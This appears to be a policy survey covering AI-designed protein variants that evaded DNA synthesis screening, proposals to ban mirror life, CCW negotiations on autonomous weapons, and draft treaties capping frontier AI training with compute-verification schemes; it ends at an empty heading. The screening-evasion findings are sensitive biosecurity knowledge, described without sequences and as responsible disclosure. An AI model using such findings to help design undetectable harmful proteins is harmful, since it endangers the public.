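Screening software mainly recognises sequences that resemble known threats. AI can now design proteins that differ from natural ones in sequence but might work in the same way, so the software might miss them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*, tested this. The researchers used AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins and ran the designs through four screening tools. They did not make any of the proteins.

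Thousands of the designs passed undetected. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies develops one of the tools, tried 10,000 versions of one toxin, and the software caught almost none of them. He told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), that his "heart froze up" at the result. After updates, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous designs in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec. It is unclear how much the remaining 3% matters, because the researchers could only predict which proteins would work.

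The team handled the discovery as software companies handle a new security flaw. They first told the people who could fix it, then worked with them on a repair and published only after the updates were available. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* describes this work with four DNA synthesis companies. The companies compete, but they all stood to lose if a customer misused an order, and a similar shared interest led nuclear operators to exchange accident reports.

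The researchers also had to decide how much to publish. Other scientists needed the data to check the results and improve the tools, but the same data could help someone with bad intentions. The journal accepted a compromise in which IBBIS holds the sensitive material. Applicants give their identity, employer and purpose, a committee reviews the request, and approved applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. More sensitive material requires a stricter review. The arrangement resembles managed access in chemical inspections, but it means that scientists who doubt the results need a private body's permission to check them.

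A supplier could have followed the accepted practice of the time and still missed these designs. Such standards need repeated testing against new methods, a task the 2026 American policy assigns to NIST. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) retested four updated tools and confirmed that they were effective, but said that developing other approaches to screening is urgent as AI advances. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks it will be harder to recognise harmful proteins that do not correspond to any known threat.

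### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would have these molecules reversed.

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might not respond to a mirror bacterium. Its natural enemies might not recognise it either, so it could spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to fund work with that aim, unless new evidence showed that the danger was not serious.

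The warning carried weight partly because several of the scientists behind it had once hoped to create such an organism, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) notes. In 2025 Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the analysis and supported its main findings. Scientists, ethicists and officials then discussed the subject at Asilomar in California and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris.

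Participants at Asilomar signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless later research "convincingly demonstrates" that the risks would not be severe. A UNESCO bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse.

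There is probably time to negotiate a ban. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. But researchers have already made some of the parts, including mirror enzymes, and the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing (BBC Science Focus). The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) identifies complete mirror genomes and sets of mirror proteins as possible key steps toward a mirror organism.

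The United States took the firmest action in July 2026, when a new policy on dangerous biological research barred federal funding for mirror-life research and several kinds of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Jay Bhattacharya, the head of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some categories of research were "too risky to pursue" (Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)). Violators can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new life sciences grants for five years. However, no government had passed a law against the research, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy.

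The UN bodies have made recommendations but have not opened treaty talks. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests an international code of conduct as a medium-term measure, under which scientists and funders would voluntarily commit not to create mirror bacteria. It hopes these commitments would lead to further steps, so even supporters of a prohibition expect to begin with nonbinding measures.

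### Objections to a ban, and replies

Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, argues that a ban is premature. He says stopping now would be like banning alternating current before anyone had electrified a city (*Mirror Life*). Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and they provoke a milder immune response. Mirror DNA might store data for a long time, and mirror enzymes might break down plastics.

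Supporters of the ban reply that nearly all of these benefits come from molecules and do not require a living mirror organism. Chemists can already make small mirror molecules, and Adamala and her colleagues said they did not want to stop such work. Supporters also think the best time to prohibit mirror bacteria is before anyone can make them, because nobody could recall an organism that had escaped and begun to spread. The comparison with electricity is weak here because engineers could switch off a dangerous power line.

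The reply works less well for the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that assemble proteins, and a mirror version could make large mirror proteins that chemists find hard to produce. Zhu's side expects this to greatly speed up drug discovery. But a mirror ribosome would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Forbidding it would stop work with real medical value, while forbidding only the finished organism would let this research continue and leave less time to react later. Scientists who agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria can therefore still disagree about which earlier research to forbid.

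Critics also say that the danger is theoretical, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to study. That is true, but it leaves open who should bear the burden of proof. Researchers can test some of the claims safely, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. The Asilomar wording would lift the restriction if the evidence changed, but it does not specify who would decide that the evidence was convincing.

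Experience with the new American policy supports the worry about breadth. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of dangerous research, said its vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict. Officials had earlier paused 40 projects for review, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These examples concern pathogen research generally, not mirror life, but they show how a ban with unclear limits can affect work it was not meant to cover.

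### Why one technology got a standard and the other a proposed ban

The most obvious reason to screen gene synthesis orders rather than ban synthesis is that laboratories everywhere depend on synthetic DNA. A ban would stop the development of vaccines and medicines to prevent misuse by very few customers, so it makes sense to screen for those customers. Mirror bacteria have no users, suppliers or military role, so banning them completely would sacrifice little, at least for now, unlike the ban on all motor vehicles that Coe and Vaynman imagined.

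A ban on creating mirror bacteria is also easier to define than a rule about which DNA orders to refuse. A sequence that a vaccine laboratory needs may be dangerous in other hands, so suppliers have to judge the customer's purpose, much as the general purpose criterion defines weapons by their intended use. The proposed ban on mirror bacteria would apply whatever the scientist intended, because the organism could escape from a peaceful laboratory too. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, would allow a state to create mirror life for a peaceful purpose.

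Mirror life is harder to define in the earlier stages of research. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, describes a continuum from simple mixtures of molecules that cannot reproduce to cells with their own genomes. Rules based on fixed categories fit such systems badly, and she recommends judging them by their properties and intended use. A ban on mirror life could apply once a system can reproduce, with closer review of the steps just before that point.

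Gene synthesis screening is useful from the first few participants, while a ban on mirror life needs almost universal support. If one country refuses to screen, its suppliers may gain customers, but screening elsewhere still makes dangerous material harder to get. Restraint everywhere else might be worth very little if a single laboratory created and released a mirror bacterium. Staying out of the ban is currently less tempting than refusing to screen because mirror life offers no immediate profit, although a valuable mirror ribosome could change that.

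The United States enforces both its gene synthesis screening rules and its restriction on mirror-life research through federal funding. Researchers who violate either can lose that funding for up to five years, but neither policy covers privately funded laboratories. Officials have better ways to find violations of the screening rules, because suppliers keep records of orders and NIST will test the screening software. For the mirror-life restriction, they rely mostly on grant applications and on researchers and universities to identify risky work themselves.

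An international ban would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Satellites could not tell a laboratory working on mirror cells from any other, and routine inspections of biology laboratories would face the objections that drug companies raised in 2001. But the work would probably need unusual materials in large quantities, and suppliers could check who was ordering them. If so, a ban on mirror life would depend on the kind of customer screening that DNA companies already do.

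Downs and colleagues would call a mirror-life ban shallow at this stage, because hardly anyone would have to give up something they have. This makes the ban easier to negotiate, but early compliance would prove little. The first serious test would come when a laboratory that had spent years developing the components had to stop before building a mirror cell.

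## Autonomous weapons: a proposed treaty and voluntary declarations

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Some are decades old, such as the guns on many warships that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would react too slowly. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies have begun to use drones that can finish an attack by themselves.

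Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols that ban or restrict particular arms. They have spent longer on a possible ban here than on any other AI question. From 2023, some of these governments also promoted voluntary declarations on military AI.

### The dispute over the definition

The CCW parties gave the work to a group of government experts. The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Setting the type of target in advance does not count as intervention. If an officer sends a drone to attack any tank in an area, the drone is autonomous because it chooses which tank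 to attack.

China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", according to the SIPRI yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Most states wanted to drop it because it might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects. The draft keeps the word but adds that a weapon is still covered if it can be used without killing anyone.

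States also disagreed about whether to include the word "identify" in the definition. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that perform all three tasks, since a looser definition might include ordinary guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand and others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could exclude too many weapons. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disputes to states' interests in how many types of weapon a future agreement would cover.

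A ban can be defined so narrowly that states give up almost nothing by supporting it. In 2022 China proposed to prohibit only "unacceptable" systems, meaning lethal weapons that act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately and keep learning in ways their makers did not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban without giving up anything useful.

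### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. That law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. The second tier would permit all other autonomous weapons but restrict their use. For example, a commander might have to limit how long a weapon searches, how large an area it covers and what kinds of target it may attack.

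The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for a wider ban, covering autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and any that are designed or used to attack people. Under this proposal, a weapon that attacks only radar stations could remain legal, with limits.

Critics object that the first tier is redundant, because it is already illegal to use a weapon that cannot comply with the law. Russia says existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and sees no convincing reason for new prohibitions, according to the automatic transcript of a September 2026 meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Austria replied at the same meeting that without common rules each country would interpret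 the law for itself. The treaty's supporters can also answer the argument about civilians, because the second tier would leave a more precise weapon legal.

The harder disagreement is over whether existing law already requires human control. In 2025 most states endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which lets the amount of control vary with the situation. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that the law already implies such control, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance on how to comply. On the American view, a treaty requiring human control would create a new duty rather than spell out an existing one, which gives the United States more reason to resist it.

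### The blinding-laser precedent

Campaigners often cite the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers to show that states can forbid a weapon before armies use it widely. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. At the time, a Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that could damage eyesight, and the American armed forces were developing lasers too. The Pentagon had resisted restrictions but changed its policy in September 1995, weeks before the conference that adopted the protocol. It then cancelled a laser weapon that was close to production. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council later joined the protocol.

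Critics doubt that the success of the ban on blinding lasers would transfer to autonomous weapons. The protocol forbids only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could accept it and keep lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling sensors. Autonomy is harder to separate out because engineers can add it to almost any weapon, sometimes with a software update. Blinding lasers also offered little that other weapons did not, whereas an autonomous drone can keep fighting when the enemy jams its signals. Autonomous weapons are also already in use, so states can no longer ban them in advance, as they did with blinding lasers.

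Supporters can reply that they want to prohibit only some autonomous weapons, just as the protocol left most lasers legal. The precedent is therefore relevant to a narrow ban, provided the major powers can do without the weapons such a ban would cover. The convention's consensus rule also does not always prevent agreement, since negotiators adopted the laser protocol under it after the United States changed its position.

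### The expert group's text

The CCW parties set up the expert group in 2016, and it first met in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 the parties gave it a new mandate to draft by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to finish by 2026. States could therefore work on the content without first deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

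The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round of comments. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report includes a shared description of the weapons, along with passages on human control, accountability and risk reduction. French diplomats said it also confirmed the two-tier approach.

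Delegations dropped some provisions to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama said the lost material included practical guidance on how to exercise human control. France said the text also lacked, among other things, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings and legal reviews of weapons after modification.

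States then drew different conclusions from the same report. Austria argued that further discussion would settle nothing and that negotiations should begin. The United States wanted more meetings and specialist subgroups to give experts time to work out how existing law applies. India wanted the group to continue its deliberations, warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different security conditions. China supported the development of new rules and a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but did not call for a treaty. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

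### How many states want a treaty

The Stop Killer Robots campaign's totals vary because they measure different kinds of support. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from its monitoring arm, Automated Decision Research, counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument. By September 2026, 76 states had backed negotiations based on the expert group's text. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members, but a majority is not enough to open negotiations there.

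The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions do not bind states or the CCW.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
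| October 2026, disarmament committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the next one, a change that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the new administration. India moved the other way, and in 2025 neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. China abstained that year. The 2026 text was the most direct, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

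### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that the parties negotiate a protocol in 2027 and 2028, with 15 days of talks each year. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted a draft within one year. Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how Schialer's proposal shrank. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, the diplomatic sign for disputed text. On Friday delegates considered a "framework protocol", which few of them seemed to understand. That night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the text still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, after Russian objections,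 it no longer contained the word "negotiate" or the reference to prohibitions.

The outcome extends the expert group's work to the end of 2028 and keeps the veto. Switzerland, which presided, called it a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to JURIST. It is a step forward in that the group now has to produce an instrument instead of elements for one. But Russia and the United States, which have both said they prefer voluntary guidelines, can still block a binding instrument.

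Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. They could use the General Assembly, which votes by majority, or negotiate outside the UN, as supporters of the bans on land mines and cluster munitions did. Russia, which has a veto in the current forum, calls other forums counterproductive. South Africa, which wants negotiations to begin, also warned against moving, because spreading the talks over several forums could deepen the divisions between states. The land-mine ban greatly reduced the use and trade of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia.

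### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. It covers all military AI, including software that advises commanders. Endorsing governments promise to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train personnel, test systems throughout their life cycles and be able to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. They also promise to publish suitable information about how they do this.

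The declaration does not ban any weapons and has no inspectors. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but Russia, China and India had not. The first version included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The revised version omitted it, though Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a similar statement in 2024.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a broader series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced a non-binding document.

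| Summit | Document | Support | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 states, including the United States | China, Russia |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 states attending | United States, China, Russia |

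Support fell as the documents became more specific, although the change of government in Washington also contributed. The first document only urged responsible use, while the third contained 20 principles on subjects such as clear chains of command and national oversight. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine were among those that accepted the third.

A General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2025 called for even less from governments, scheduling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. 167 states voted for it, and the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. Under the substitute hypothesis, opponents of a treaty should promote voluntary measures, and American preferences in the CCW fit this. But by 2026 the United States was rejecting some voluntary measures too. Many supporters of a treaty, including Austria, had endorsed the Political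 Declaration, so they evidently did not think it would replace a treaty.

### Confidence-building measures and secrecy

In September 2026 the United States proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and described this as a transparency and confidence-building measure. India suggested similar exchanges on how governments carry out the agreed elements. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged regional groups of states to develop their own measures.

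Other proposals deal with encounters between armed forces. In 2021 the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States could agree on how autonomous vessels and aircraft should behave near foreign forces, mark these craft so that others recognise them, or keep them out of certain areas. If an autonomous boat malfunctioned and came too close to a warship, its owner could explain this before the other side treated the approach as an attack.

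Such rules are feasible because captains can see how a vessel behaves, but they cannot see whether a person approved its target. A drone may look the same whether a person or software chooses each target, and its owner can switch from one to the other between missions. To prove which was used, the owner would have to disclose mission logs, test results or the software itself, which might show an enemy what the drone fails to recognise and how to deceive it. This is a severe form of the trade-off between transparency and security, and it affects a treaty more than an exchange of policies. States can publish their procedures at little risk, but outsiders cannot confirm that their forces follow them.

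### Effects on states' conduct

Neither the treaty effort nor the voluntary declarations have clearly changed what any state builds or uses. The Political Declaration largely repeats existing American practice. A Pentagon directive had required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, along with senior review of certain autonomous weapons. Other endorsers may have improved their testing or legal reviews because of the declaration, but they have published too little for outsiders to tell. Ukraine accepted the 2026 principles while expanding its use of AI-guided drones, which is consistent with the principles because they do not forbid any weapon.

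The CCW talks have changed what governments say more than what they do. States that disagreed for years about what an autonomous weapon is now share a description, and even Russia affirms the need for human control, though it wants each state to decide what form that takes. Military practice has moved faster than the talks, especially in Ukraine. No government has announced cancelling or redesigning an autonomous weapon because of the talks or the voluntary declarations, as the United States did with its laser in 1995.

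## Proposals to ban or cap the most advanced AI, and how they would be verified

Some proposals would limit how capable AI becomes, whoever develops it, whereas the talks on autonomous weapons concern its military use. These proposals apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and some would ban superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at every mental task. Researchers and campaigners wrote them, and no government has adopted one.

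### The appeals of 2025

In September 2025, as world leaders met at the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. The appeal asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, what people must never do with it, and how to enforce these limits. Its examples included letting AI control nuclear weapons, but it left governments to choose the red lines.

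A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called only for a ban on developing superintelligence and set no deadline. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

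By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any red lines. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons came before the appeal.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Neither appeal explained how governments would enforce a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) published a 15-article treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. They concede that bans are not usually the best response to dangerous technology, but consider superintelligence an exception because nobody could recover from a mistake with it. Their agreement would postpone superintelligence,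 possibly for decades.

The draft sets compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation above which training is restricted or supervised. They are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Limiting what AI systems can do directly would be ideal, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Computation used in training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
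|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The developer discloses its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations to retrain a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

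The ban would start below the level developers had already reached. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that number. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for more efficient methods. Governments have set higher thresholds, without banning training above them. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra safety duties from 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 American executive order, which Trump has since revoked, required companies to report training above 10²⁶.

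The draft enforces its limits through the specialised chips that developers need in large numbers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the equipment in a declared data centre open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register clusters above this threshold. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

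Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give those states a reason to join, much as the chemical convention's trade restrictions do.

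The draft restricts research as well as chips, because researchers could otherwise find ways to do more with fewer chips. Governments would have to prevent or supervise work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden research. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. But they acknowledge that knowledge of how to build AI has already spread through companies and universities.

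The United States and China would form an executive council, each with a veto. This weakens the draft's inspections of suspected sites. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the council approved unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates by requiring continuous checks at declared data centres and letting both governments use their own intelligence.

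Violators and states that never joined would face what the draft calls "Protective Actions". Governments would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed or time ran out, a government could sabotage computers, seize chips or attack a data centre. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as one precedent, although Iran had no nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine anyone bombing a data centre in the United States or China, so this part of the draft is mainly a threat to weaker states.

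Scher and colleagues sketch a possible route to the agreement that begins with transparency, because they do not expect governments to accept the whole agreement at once. The United States and China would issue a joint declaration, report to each other confidentially every year on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs, much as the United States and Russia do for missile launches. They would test inspection methods before agreeing on limits. Supporters of the most far-reaching ban therefore rely on the stepping-stone hypothesis.

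### A treaty that allows development under audit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposed a less drastic treaty. Companies could train models above a compute threshold if they accepted audits. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain, would set the threshold and examine each model's inner workings at intervals during its development. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and risk management. If an institute found the danger unacceptable, states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China as members.

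The institutes would find it hard to choose a threshold. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A power to pause also depends on tests that are still unreliable. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. A model that cannot perform a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers difficult biology questions might not be able to help a beginner make a weapon.

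Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive. Some want developers to show that a model is safe, as companies must in other high-risk industries, while others look for test results alarming enough to justify a pause. The conditional treaty contains elements of both. Institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, but the duty to pause begins when they determine that it is unacceptable. It is unclear what happens if they cannot tell. National loyalty could make disputes over inconclusive tests worse, because security rules may allow only American officials to examine American models closely, and China would then have to trust their verdict.

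The conditional treaty would sacrifice much less than MIRI's draft if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated, but MIRI's draft would work better if the fears were justified and the tests missed the danger.

### How a limit should end

A cap on AI would limit its benefits as well as its risks, so governments will want to know when it will end. MIRI's draft has no fixed term. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once certain conditions are met, including years of success in solving problems of AI control. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain subject to protective actions. These terms are much stricter than the withdrawal clauses in arms treaties, and a government that expected to change its mind might never sign.

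In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper presented in July, Finke (2026) treats how such agreements would end as the main problem. Finke surveyed the exit clauses of major arms and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The clauses mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

Finke proposes a five-year limit on training computation, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept those conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has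 taken. Finke wants parties to have time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

A fixed term would make it easier to join, but, as Finke recognises, companies that expected the limit to expire could use the final months to prepare for a rush. A government that wanted the limit to end could also reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend it.

### Checking compliance

Inspectors would need to know what the declared chips are doing and whether anyone has undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describe methods that inspectors could combine roughly as follows.

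1. They would count the chips, starting with the manufacturers' sales records and comparing them with customs data and owners' declarations. Satellites and electricity records would help to find large sites.
2. They would visit data centres to confirm the count, then install cameras to make sure that nobody moved the chips.
3. They would check what the chips were computing. Operators would keep a log, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the logged work on a computer that both sides trusted. They would then add up the hours. If the logs accounted for nearly all the chips' time, too little would remain for a forbidden training run.
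4. Hardware could do some of this checking automatically. A secure processor on or beside each chip would record its activity and control which other chips it could communicate with, and its casing might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Separate devices could measure the data passing between chips or the power they used.
5. Inspectors would interview staff, and anyone who reported a violation would get protection and, under MIRI's draft, asylum abroad.

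| Method | What it can detect | What it would expose | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips that someone bought but did not declare | How much computing power a state has, and where | Could begin now, though smuggled chips leave gaps |
| Inspecting data centres | Missing or additional chips | The site's equipment and security | Yes, if states grant access |
| Repeating declared work | False logs and unexplained chip time | Code, data and models, unless the shared computer is secure | No, both the secure computers and better tests are still to come |
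| Hardware guarantees | Undeclared training, and chips in the wrong place | Little if the device is secure, but a hidden flaw could expose almost everything | Only in part; strong versions need years of work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites, forged records and forbidden research | Trade and state secrets, and the informants themselves | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |

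Counting chips works best at large sites. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Sites with fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone would give the wrong total.

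One verification method would reveal very little about a data centre's work, because inspectors would not have to see any code. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still run an existing model, but they could not efficiently train a large new one together. Scher and Thiergart expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to make sure that nobody added faster cables.

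Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, are optimistic about verification in the long run. They identify six largely independent layers: security features in chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, sensors for power use and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Any one layer, fully developed, might be enough to verify compliance. But the researchers warn that states could probably get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, and many of the devices have not yet been built or stress-tested.

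Scher and Thiergart also judge that most methods need years of development, and note that more physical access can often replace missing technology. This is true, but it involves a trade-off between transparency and security, because an agreement signed soon would have to rely on foreign inspectors inside some of the world's most valuable and secret facilities. Better hardware would let inspectors verify compliance while seeing less, and governments could pay for it now without agreeing to any limit.

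### From a threshold to chips and days

MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips depends on how long they would take to reach its two thresholds. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Assume that a developer uses 8-bit numbers and that the chips achieve half their maximum speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic. Each chip then does about 989 trillion useful operations a second, and 16 chips together do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. The time to reach the monitoring threshold is

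10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The forbidden level is a hundred times higher and would take a hundred times as long. The same assumptions give the times for larger clusters:

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 390 | 7 hours | 30 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

A small company could cross the monitoring threshold in about a week without declaring its chips, but would take much longer to reach the forbidden level. A large data centre could reach that level in little more than a day, so occasional inspections would not be enough. The limit also depends on small clusters staying separate. If someone linked 25 undeclared groups of 16 chips without losing speed, they could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. The draft therefore treats linked chips as one cluster and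 restricts research on training across many sites.

### Objections and replies

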